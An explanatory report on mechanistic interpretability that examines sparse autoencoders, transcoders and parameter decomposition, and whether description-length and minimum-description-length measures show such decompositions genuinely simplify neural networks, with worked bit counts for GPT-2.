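# Description length and explanation complexity as tests of progress in decomposing neural networks

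## Sparse dictionaries, replacement models and description length

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal states and the operations that produce them. Much of the work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict the next piece of a text from what came before. These models learn to predict through training, which sets their parameters, often billions of numbers, so nobody writes the procedure they follow. A trained model turns each text into long lists of unlabelled numbers. To interpret these lists, researchers use a sparse dictionary, which rewrites each one as a combination of a few entries from a large learned table. They hope that every entry stands for something a person can name.

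Such a rewriting explains the network only if it is in some way simpler than the original. Whether it is simpler is far from obvious, since the tables can have tens of millions of entries and still miss part of what they describe. Description length, a quantity from information theory, can be used to measure the rewriting's complexity in bits.

### Activations, layers and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 entries. A series of layers then revises each vector. The values at any point in the network are its activations, which change with the text, while its parameters stay fixed after training.

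Each layer works in two steps, described in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). Attention brings in information from other tokens. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes the results through a simple nonlinear function (often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero) and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. Both steps add their output to the token's vector, so it accumulates the contributions of all earlier layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of attention. When a passage has mentioned Aunt Sally once and reaches the word "Aunt" again, attention carries information forward from the earlier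 "Sally", and the network predicts "Sally".

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one kind of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property or variable that the network itself represents or computes with. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, as directions arranged like the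 points of a pentagon.

Those directions are not at right angles, so the features interfere. If the directions form a regular pentagon, a feature at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on each of the two opposite directions (these figures come from trigonometry, not from the paper). A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small threshold can remove the positive ones, as long as the features are sparse, meaning that several seldom occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

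Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the neuron that responds to two features, even though the features never occur together.

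### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard way to look for features that no single neuron carries. It takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first computes one number for each entry i in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here b is a fixed offset, wᵢ is the pattern to which entry i responds, and cᵢ shifts the point at which it switches on. The product wᵢ · (x − b) measures how far the vector points along the pattern. For most entries the result is negative and ReLU makes it zero. The decoder, a table of directions dᵢ of length one, then rebuilds the vector:

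x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average, over 8 billion activation vectors in this case:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes activations towards zero, so a larger λ gives fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active entries, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The directions must have fixed length because, as Barez and colleagues explain, an SAE could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match, which would lower the penalty without increasing sparsity. The L1 penalty also makes activations smaller than they should be. Newer designs avoid this by keeping only the k largest entries (TopK) or by learning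 a separate threshold for each entry (JumpReLU).

A latent is one unit of such a dictionary, with its pattern and its direction. Much of the literature calls it a feature, but using that word assumes that the unit matches something the network represents, so this report distinguishes between the two terms.

Some latents do look like good matches. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of the 512 neurons in their one-layer model into 4,096 latents, one of which responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron matches Arabic script nearly as well. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

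Researchers usually summarise an SAE with two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of squared error to total variance. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) cite a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and an explained variance of 93%, so the latents leave 7% of the variance unexplained.

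### Transcoders, replacement models and error nodes

An SAE describes a state of the network and is silent about how the network reached it. A transcoder has the same structure but a different target: from the input to an MLP it predicts that MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train it on the loss

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Since it does the same job as the MLP, it can take the MLP's place. They measure its fidelity by making that swap and recording how much worse the whole network then predicts the next token.

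The swap also makes it possible to describe connections between latents that are the same for every text. When a latent in an early layer feeds one in a later layer through the residual stream, its direct contribution is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later latent's encoder pattern. Only the activation varies with the text, so the dot product describes a fixed connection between the two latents. SAEs on either side of an ordinary MLP have no such constant, because the MLP's response to a given change varies with the rest of its input.

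A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea across layers. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the reconstruction at layer 10 sums contributions from latents at layers 1 to 10. Ameisen and colleagues adopted this design because ordinary transcoders often represent the same thing repeatedly across layers. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents. The CLT reduced this chain to latents in the first layer. The shorter chain is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it misdescribes the network if the network really builds up the signal step by step.

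A replacement model substitutes a CLT reconstruction for every MLP and leaves attention unchanged. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer network gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To exclude easy predictions, they tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors compound because an error at one layer disturbs the input to the next.

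To study a single prompt, the same researchers therefore correct the replacement model. They run the original network, subtract each reconstructed MLP output from the real one, and add the difference to the replacement model as a fixed term, called an error node. They also hold the attention patterns and the network's internal rescaling factors at their original values. The corrected model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the latents are right.

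An attribution graph drawn from the corrected model shows how active latents, input tokens and error nodes contribute to one output on one prompt. Error nodes feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them, so any path traced back to one stops there. This matters little on many prompts. But when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

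### Bits, codes and models

Description length is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a sender must transmit to a receiver using a code they agreed on in advance. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a string of 10,000 zeros and ones, about a fifth of them ones. The totals below come from applying Grünwald's formulas, assuming that exactly 2,000 symbols are ones and that the receiver already knows the string's length.

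Sent as it stands, the string costs 10,000 bits. Now let the sender use a model, a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability 1/5. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on an outcome of probability p, so a 1 costs 2.32 bits and a 0 only 0.32. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is 0.72 bits per symbol. This average is the entropy of the coin,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and it brings the string down to about 7,219 bits. But the receiver cannot decode the string without knowing the bias, so the sender has to transmit that too. The count of ones is enough. Under a simple code for whole numbers that Grünwald describes, a number k costs 2 log₂ k + 1 bits, or 23 bits for 2,000. The total is 7,242 bits.

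A message in this form, first a model and then the data encoded with its help, is a two-part code. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to prefer the model that makes the whole message shortest:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model)

Both terms affect which description is shortest. For a string of ten symbols with two ones, the same scheme takes 7.2 bits for the data and 3 for the model, slightly more than the 10 bits of the plain string, so including the bias does not shorten the description. A "model" that lists all 10,000 symbols leaves nothing to encode afterwards but takes 10,000 bits itself, so memorising the data saves nothing.

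The weakness is in L(model). Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, and that someone who chooses the code after seeing the data can encode the whole string in a single bit. For neural networks, the sender must also choose a precision for rounding the parameters, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this choice shifts the balance between the two terms.

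Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the scheme to SAEs, with the network's activations as the data. The sender transmits the latent activations for each token and, once, the decoder that turns them back into vectors. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to choose among SAEs by the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but found that this score did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with hundreds of active latents per token and low error could score better than sparser runs with higher error. It is hard to judge how much this counts against MDL, since any such score depends on how heavily it weights error.

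A description length has to account for error because activations are real numbers, and sending them exactly could take any number of bits. The sender approximates them instead, trading off the rate, which is the number of bits sent, against the distortion, which is how far the receiver's version departs from the original, in squared error or in the network's predictions. For example, if the sender rounds each of GPT-2's 768 numbers to an evenly spaced grid, one more bit per number halves the spacing, cuts the squared error to about a quarter and adds 768 bits per token. The bit counts of two explanations are therefore comparable only at equal distortion, or after adding the bits needed to correct the less accurate one. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, take the first approach and look for the least complex explanation within a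 fixed tolerance. They argue that this suits interpretability because researchers have the network itself and do not have to infer it from noisy measurements.

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, of which 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Sending that explanation in full would require the dictionary, the active latents for every token, and a correction for the reconstruction error. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) agree that interpretability demands minimum description length, "but of what kind of description?" If a dictionary can be larger than its network and still leave some error, it is unclear in what sense it simplifies the network.

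## What an explanation's description length should measure: activations, computation or behaviour

A description length is defined only once the message, its receiver and the language are specified. Researchers have applied the term to at least three messages about a neural network: the activations it produces on a dataset, the function it computes, and a single fact about its behaviour. An explanation that shortens the description of one of these may not shorten the description of the others.

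### Three messages about one network

To show the scale, the calculations below use the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained for their experiments. It has 67 million parameters, vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. The calculations assume 16 bits per parameter, 8 bits per activation and a receiver who knows the network's architecture.

Sending the activations at one layer takes 6,144 bits per token, so the total grows with the dataset. Sending the function means sending the parameters, which takes 1.07 billion bits once, regardless of how much text the network processes.

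A receiver who has the parameters can compute every activation from the text, which takes at most 16 bits per token to send. Once a dataset passes about 175,000 tokens, sending the whole network and the text takes fewer bits than sending the full activations of a single layer. An SAE shortens the activation message, but interpretability researchers already have the network, so they don't need that message. An SAE is useful to them only if it is easier to understand than the network, and saving bits is at best a sign that it might be.

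A fact about behaviour can have a far shorter description. Naming the most likely next token after a given prompt takes at most 16 bits, but it doesn't explain the prediction. This is why the Alignment Research Center's surprise accounting adds the bits in an explanation to the surprise that remains once the explanation is given.

### Complexity under a limit on error

Gauderis and colleagues take the network's function as the thing to send. They separate a network's semantics, meaning what its parts and the whole compute, from its syntax, meaning the division into parts and the wiring between them. The semantics stay fixed, while researchers may redraw the syntax. An interpretation then gives each part a description in human terms, which has to agree with what someone would conclude from studying the part's behaviour alone. The two-part code becomes

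L(function) = L(explanation) + L(function given explanation)

The first term is the explanation's complexity. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation, so it is smaller when the explanation is more faithful.

Since a trained network contains no measurement noise, Gauderis and colleagues minimise the length of the explanation within a set limit on error, rather than the combined length of the explanation and its corrections. The researcher therefore has to state how much of the network may go unexplained. When the combined length is minimised, the code determines this amount through how many bits it assigns to explanations relative to corrections.

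Gauderis and colleagues require compositional faithfulness, which means that a reader must be able to reconstruct what each part f computes, to within a tolerance ε, from the description of that part. Limiting only the error in the output would be too weak, because an explanation could reach the right output through a different computation from the network's.

d(f, reconstruction of f) ≤ ε for every part f

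This rules out describing a part as "a mathematical function", which is true but doesn't help anyone rebuild it. Researchers can choose the distance d. They can measure it on ordinary text to test whether the explanation matches what normally happens, or under interventions to test whether the explanation predicts the effect of changing something.

Gauderis and colleagues say that reconstructing the parts necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true when the tolerance ε is zero, but when ε is positive, small errors can build up from layer to layer, as they do in replacement models, so the behaviour of the whole should be checked separately.

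Complexity is harder to measure, because it concerns descriptions in human terms. Gauderis and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that has a part they can compute:

L(explanation) ≤ L_rep + L_int

Here L_rep, the representation complexity, is the total length of the descriptions of the parts and their wiring. L_int, the interpretation complexity, is the length of the description of the procedure that translates what the parts compute into human terms. The explanation's shortest description cannot be longer than L_rep + L_int, because the parts, the wiring and the translation procedure are enough to produce the explanation.

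The theorem assumes that structure and behaviour lead to exactly the same interpretation. It also assumes that running a procedure on some data never produces an output that takes longer to describe than the procedure and the data combined. Idealised measures of description length have this property up to a small correction, but a practical code may not.

To lower the bound, researchers can look for a compressive refinement, which is a new division into parts that preserves the function and does not raise L_rep. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with 64 inputs and four outputs that identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 bits for each box or wire in the diagram. The last row of the table uses the same bit counts for a version they do not consider.

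| Division of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared stage feeding the animal and colour outputs | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same stage feeding only the animal outputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |
| Two separate matrices, with no intermediate stage | 7 | 128 | 1,136 |

Removing a connection between the two tasks cuts the description from 1,824 to 1,744 bits and makes it clearer. The last row is shorter still, because in a linear network the intermediate stage and the animal outputs multiply together into one small matrix. But if the trained network has that intermediate stage, the shortest version omits it. Gauderis and colleagues allow this in practice, since their relaxed form of refinement requires only that the whole function match within a tolerance, so the shortest refinement may describe a simpler network that happens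 to do the same thing.

Under their parsimony criterion, a refinement is worth making when the fall in L_rep is at least as large as any rise in L_int. This follows from the definitions by rearranging the inequality, provided that both versions use the same translation procedure. The criterion compares upper bounds, so meeting it does not prove that the explanation itself has become shorter.

The paper's claim that compression yields more concise explanations also assumes a comonotonic code, meaning one under which a version of the network with a shorter encoding is never harder to interpret. Compression then always helps, but only because the code already ranks networks by how well people understand them. Gauderis and colleagues do not construct such a code, and they say the code in their worked example is not comonotonic. Their reason to hope for one is that the regularities a network uses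 are often the ones people use to understand the same task. Their theorems do not depend on this conjecture. If it fails for some network, they expect the search under a comonotonic code to find no successful compression.

### Counting the parameters an input uses

A separate line of work looks for a short description of a network's parameters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights. Each component is as simple as possible, and each input needs as few of them as possible.

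Simplicity here means low rank. A matrix of rank one is the product of a single column and a single row, so a 768 × 768 matrix of this kind takes 1,536 numbers to specify instead of 589,824. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products. With C components in total, the description length for an input x is

L(x) = sum, over the components that x uses, of (log₂ C + α × rank)

The term log₂ C is the number of bits needed to name the component. Braun and colleagues define α as the number of bits needed to state how strongly each rank-one piece affects the output. They add a separate penalty for any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.

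An invented example shows how the formula determines whether two pieces count as one component. Let C be 1,024, so that a name takes 10 bits, and let α be 8. Two rank-one pieces are each used on 100 of 1,000 inputs. As separate components they take 18 bits per use, or 3,600 bits in total. Merged into one component of rank two, they take 26 bits on every input that uses either piece. If the same 100 inputs use both, the merged version takes 2,600 bits. If only 50 inputs use both, the merged component is used on 150 inputs and takes 3,900 bits. Merging gives a shorter description when at least 62 inputs use both.

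That threshold depends on α. When α is 32, merging shortens the description only if there are at least 87 shared inputs. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that α sets the resolution of the decomposition. When α is zero, all the components merge back into the original network, and as α grows without limit, every component has rank one. Description length alone therefore does not determine how many components a network has.

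Later versions have the same aim but a different method. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) start from rank-one pieces that each belong to a single weight matrix. The pieces are therefore simple by construction, and the training loss only has to reduce how many of them each input needs. They test which pieces an input doesn't need by removing random amounts of the supposedly unneeded ones and checking that the output stays the same.

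The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues also searches for the most damaging removals. It adds a penalty on frequent use, because a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs. They also justify this penalty by counting bits. An error in a piece's parameters does harm on every input that uses it, so a frequently used piece needs greater precision, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of its uses. Before averaging, a piece used n times incurs a penalty of n log₂(1 + n). One piece used 500 times incurs about 4,484, while two pieces used 250 times each incur about 3,986 together, so the penalty favours splitting the jobs.

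The same researchers explain that their formula for grouping pieces, which closely resembles the one above, has two terms because each is for a different receiver. Someone who wants explanations for a whole dataset can receive the full dictionary of components once and after that needs only names, but someone who wants to understand a single input needs the matrices themselves. In their decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, a token uses 205 of about 10,000 pieces on average. Naming those 205 takes about 2,700 bits, while sending the pieces themselves takes between 5 and 13 million bits, assuming 16 bits per number, depending on which weight matrices they come from.

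Bushnaq and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the description length because its share becomes negligible on a large enough dataset. That holds only if the dictionary stops growing, and they describe a decomposition in which it does not. This decomposition has a separate low-rank component for each training input, which gives the right output on that input alone, and one leftover component that makes the total equal the original weights. Each input uses a single simple component, so the decomposition scores very well, but it is a lookup table that does not explain how the network works.

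A code that counted the dictionary's length would penalise this lookup table for having one component per input. Bushnaq and colleagues instead exclude it by requiring that any combination of the components not needed for an input can be removed without changing the output. The lookup table fails this requirement because leaving some of the other inputs' components in place would change the output.

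Even a decomposition that passes this test describes only which parameters an input uses, not the nonlinear steps through which they interact, which are also part of the network's computation. If two networks used the same number of rank-one pieces, the formula could give both the same value even if one combined the pieces in a much more complicated way. Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure "merely a proxy" for the description length of the computation, and they know of no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

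### Why the language matters

All these lengths depend on the probabilities behind the code, and *Low-rank data modeling via the Minimum Description Length principle* (2011) describes the art of applying MDL as choosing probabilities that exploit what is already known about the data. Parameter decomposition favours low-rank matrices, while a code that lists non-zero entries favours sparse ones, so a matrix can have a short description under one and a long description under the other. For example, the 768 × 768 identity matrix has only 768 non-zero entries, but its rank is also 768, the highest possible, so writing it as a sum of rank-one pieces takes nearly 1.2 million numbers.

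Kolmogorov complexity is the best-known attempt to escape this dependence. The complexity K_U(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes a computer U output x. The computer must be universal, meaning that it can run any program if given a suitable interpreter. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

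|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This holds because an interpreter can let U run programs written for V. Putting that interpreter in front of the shortest program for V that outputs x gives a program for U that also outputs x, and is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. Since c does not depend on x, it becomes unimportant as the objects get longer.

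For a single network, however, a change of language can alter the difference between two explanations' lengths by as much as 2c, which is enough to reverse their order if the original difference is smaller than that. Gauderis and colleagues' final refinement saves 80 bits, and almost any interpreter is longer than that, so a change of language could reverse the saving.

The theorem even allows the trick Grünwald warns of, which is to design a code after the fact that sends everything in one bit. The constant between that code and an ordinary language would be about as large as the network's own description. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable in general, so researchers have to use practical codes. It is reasonable to fix the code before comparing explanations, and to trust a ranking more if it also holds under another sensible code.

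Even in an agreed language, a short description may not help a reader understand the network. Suppose a receiver has the training text and a computer that repeats calculations exactly. The training program and its random seed are then enough to recreate the 67-million-parameter model exactly. If we assume the program takes 100 kilobytes, this description is over a thousand times shorter than the parameters. Yet the receiver could rebuild the network from it without learning how the network predicts a closing bracket or a pronoun.

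Compression can also make individual parts harder to read. Gauderis and colleagues describe a refinement that saves bits by replacing parts that correspond simply to human concepts with nonlinear parts that do not. In their accounting, this lowers L_rep but raises L_int. Ayonrinde and colleagues address the problem with a condition they call independent additivity, which requires each latent to be understandable to a person separately.

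### Whether parsimony is a good guide

In the wider philosophy of science, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* that parsimony, the preference for simpler models, is an unreliable guide to the qualities scientists want. Grünwald, whose tutorial on MDL supplied the coin example, is a co-author. They distinguish parsimony by constraints, which favours models that could fit fewer patterns of data, from parsimony by components, which favours models with fewer meaningful parts. They list short description length under parsimony by constraints, although interpretability researchers often hope that it will also lead to parsimony by components.

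Dubova and colleagues argue that a model with very many parameters can still predict well, contrary to the traditional advice that too many parameters make a model fit noise. They reproduce an example in which the data come from a polynomial of degree three. A fit of degree twenty predicts badly, but one of degree one thousand predicts well again because the fitting procedure tends to produce smooth solutions. Leaving variables out of a model can also produce false conclusions. Lego sets for older children come out as more expensive than sets for younger ones, cheaper, or no different, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces.

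Their argument about understanding applies more directly to neural networks. A nonlinear model with a single parameter can trace the outline of an elephant, but nobody could learn much from the parameter's value. A model with many parameters, only a few of which respond to any given input, may be easier to interpret than a small dense one. A sparse dictionary is a model of this kind, so counting its entries could make it seem harder to interpret than it is.

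Some of this criticism does not apply to interpretability. The warnings about false conclusions concern models of a world that scientists know only through limited data, whereas interpretability researchers have full access to the network they study. A limit on error also stops an explanation from omitting too much, at least on the inputs where researchers measure the error. Dubova and colleagues themselves recommend fitting a complex model first and compressing it afterwards. Psychologists did this with about 40 million human moral decisions, using a machine-learning model to improve simpler theories of moral judgement. Researchers who decompose a trained network already have the complex model.

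Description length also penalises sparse dictionaries less than a count of parts does. Doubling the number of entries adds only one bit to the label that identifies each entry, though it also doubles the number of bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which is sent only once.

The elephant example is harder to answer, because limiting error doesn't make a compact, accurate formula readable. L_int is meant to account for the difficulty of reading it, but Gauderis and colleagues note that researchers have explored L_int much less than L_rep. In their own example, they argue that separating the two tasks does not raise L_int, but they don't quantify it.

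## The bit cost of describing activations with a sparse dictionary

Researchers have worked out bit counts in most detail for a network's activations. In *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, Zemel and Hinton (1993) trained an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and then rebuilds it, to find codes that take few bits to send. Ayonrinde and colleagues gave the first full account of how to apply the same principle to SAEs, and they call an SAE chosen this way an MDL-SAE.

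### What the sender transmits

The sender transmits the decoder once and the latent activations for each token, so the receiver doesn't need the encoder. They agree beforehand on a tolerance ε, the largest loss they will accept.

For the latent activations, Ayonrinde and colleagues give a rough upper limit on the number of bits per token:

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For a dictionary of D latents, log₂ D bits are enough to identify one latent. Another B bits encode how strongly it is active, so the L0 active latents need L0(log₂ D + B) bits in total. Inactive latents need no bits, because the receiver sets any latent the sender does not name to zero.

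Leaving out B would let the sender hide information in very precise strengths. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) warns that even small weights can "smuggle" information this way.

The formula treats all latents, and all strengths, as equally likely. A sender who knows how often each latent takes each value can use a shorter code, whose average length is the sum of the latents' entropies:

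H = −Σ pᵢ(a) log₂ pᵢ(a)

Here pᵢ(a) is the share of tokens on which latent i has the rounded value a, and the sum runs over all latents and all values. A latent that is either off or on at one fixed strength adds at most one bit per token, and a latent that is almost always off adds very little.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use this entropy to choose among SAEs in five steps:

1. Fix the tolerance ε, either for the squared error or for the network's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations.
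2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, all within the tolerance.
3. Round the latent activations more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds the tolerance, which shows how much precision they need.
4. Compute H from the rounded activations of each SAE.
5. Choose the SAE with the lowest H.

When they tried this on images of handwritten digits, the chosen SAE had latents that looked like pen strokes.

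Which SAE compresses best can depend on the error tolerance ε, because one SAE may be more accurate than another with few bits but less accurate with many. In an online discussion of their work, Ayonrinde and colleagues said they expected this to happen when every latent has the same precision, as in their experiments, but had not tested it rigorously. If it does, no single SAE compresses best at every tolerance, and a ranking is not very informative unless the researcher justifies the choice of ε.

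### GPT-2 in bits

Their main example is the public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. It describes layer 8 and comes from a set released by Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. (The 25,000 is rounded: the website Neuronpedia lists 24,576 latents for an SAE in the same set.) Ayonrinde and colleagues allow 7 bits for each strength, which is an 8-bit number without its sign, because latent activations are never negative. Naming a latent takes 14.6 bits, so the message has

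65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token.

Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. Raw activations can be negative, so each also needs a sign bit, which brings the total to 6,144 bits. But the SAE's reconstructions are less accurate, and Bloom found that using them raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.3 to 3.45. If that much error is acceptable, the sender could also round the raw activations more coarsely, which would shrink the gap between their bit cost and the SAE's.

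Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the sparse extreme, a dictionary with an entry for every possible activation vector, so that one latent is active on each token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible passages of 128 tokens, and identifying the active latent takes 1,999 bits. The paper reports a description length of 13,993 bits per token, but its formula adds the 7 bits of a float to the 1,999, which gives 2,006. When a reader asked about the difference, Ayonrinde and colleagues explained that they had multiplied the two numbers, and pointed out that 1,999 is still more than the SAE's 1,405. The SAE's description is therefore still shorter than the one-latent dictionary's, but by about 30% rather than 90%.

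The SAE's advantage depends on how the sender names the dictionary entries. The following estimates are not from the paper. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the activations at the tenth token depend only on the first ten tokens. Naming only the tokens read so far takes about 1,007 bits per position, averaged over a 128-token passage, plus 7 bits to state how many tokens there are. This is fewer bits than the SAE needs, and it reproduces the activations exactly. A dictionary also needs entries only for vectors that occur in the data. Bloom trained the SAE on 300 million tokens, and picking one entry out of 300 million takes about 28 bits, so counting bits per token does not rule out memorising the dataset.

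The SAE's own message can also be shorter. The formula counts the bits for 65 names in a particular order, but the decoder adds up the directions, so the order doesn't matter. There are 65! possible orders, so leaving out the order saves log₂ 65!, or about 302 bits, and shortens the message to 1,103 bits. The entropy formula already includes nearly all of this saving. If every latent were active equally often, the pattern of which ones are active would take about 652 bits, compared with 950 for 65 separate names.

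### Paying for the dictionary

Like Bushnaq and colleagues, Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their totals. This makes little difference for Bloom's SAE. Its decoder has 25,000 × 768, or 19.2 million, numbers. Assuming 16 bits per number, here and in the estimates below, the decoder takes about 307 million bits. The SAE uses 3,971 fewer bits per token than raw activations at 7 bits per number, so the total saving exceeds the size of the decoder after about 77,000 tokens. Spread over the 300 million training tokens, the decoder adds about one bit per token.

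The omission matters much more for the memorised dataset, which has the same flaw as the lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. If a procedure compares only H, its only safeguard against memorisation is the limited range of dictionary sizes that researchers happen to train.

For dictionaries of ordinary size, the formula shows how much sparser the descriptions must be when the dictionary grows. If D doubles to 50,000, L0 has to fall from 65 to about 62 to keep the message at 1,405 bits per token, and slightly further to offset the extra bits needed to describe the larger decoder.

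### The network as a compressor of its own activations

A harder problem is that the SAE has to be compared with GPT-2 itself. As with the 67-million-parameter model, the sender can transmit the text, at no more than 15.6 bits per token, along with GPT-2's 124 million weights.

At 16 bits per weight, the network takes 1.98 billion bits, 1.68 billion more than the SAE's decoder. But each token takes 1,389 fewer bits, so this message is shorter than the SAE's for any dataset of more than about 1.2 million tokens. Rounding the weights to 16 bits may change the activations slightly, but even with 32 bits per weight, the threshold is about 2.6 million tokens, under 1% of the data on which Bloom trained the SAE.

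The text itself can be compressed if the receiver has GPT-2. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes the standard method, arithmetic coding. It comes close to the ideal code, so the average code length per token is about the model's prediction loss. Bloom's figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 uses natural logarithms and equals 4.8 bits per token.

The table applies these figures to 300 million tokens, assuming 7 bits for each raw or memorised activation and 16 bits for each number in the SAE's decoder or GPT-2.

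| Message | Sent once (millions of bits) | Bits per token | Total (billions of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0 | 5,376 | 1,613 |
| Memorised activations | 1,612,800 | 28 | 1,621 |
| SAE | 307 | 1,405 | 422 |
| SAE, ignoring order | 307 | 1,103 | 331 |
| Text and GPT-2 | 1,984 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| Text compressed by GPT-2, and GPT-2 | 1,984 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

A better SAE is unlikely to close a gap this large. Part of the gap exists because the SAE describes each token's vector separately. If a passage is in French, for instance, the sender may have to resend a latent for French on every token. With GPT-2 as the decoder, the receiver already has the earlier text and needs only the next token.

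Repetition explains only part of the difference. Suppose the receiver needs only one vector, from a random position in a 128-token passage. The sender then has to supply all the text up to that position, which takes about 307 bits on average at 4.8 bits per token, less than a quarter of the SAE's 1,405. The rest comes from the decoders. An SAE can only add up fixed directions, whereas GPT-2 puts the text through several layers of nonlinear computation.

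Counting bits per vector makes more sense when the receiver needs the vectors. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026), one AI agent sends another a message of 1,026 vectors, about two megabytes. The paper applies the same formula to an SAE with 4,096 latents, each identified by 12 bits. For interpretability researchers, however, the decoder that gives the shortest message is the network they are trying to explain, so they can use description length to compare explanations only if they restrict the codes the sender may use.

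### Independent additivity

The restriction that Ayonrinde and colleagues choose is independent additivity. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations of the separate latents, and e is the explanation a person gives of them, the condition is

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Adding explanations can simply mean joining words together, as when several adjectives describe one ball. The argument for the condition is that a dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could remember what each pair means in combination. The condition treats each latent as a separate piece of the explanation, which is also the reason for adding up the latents' entropies one by one.

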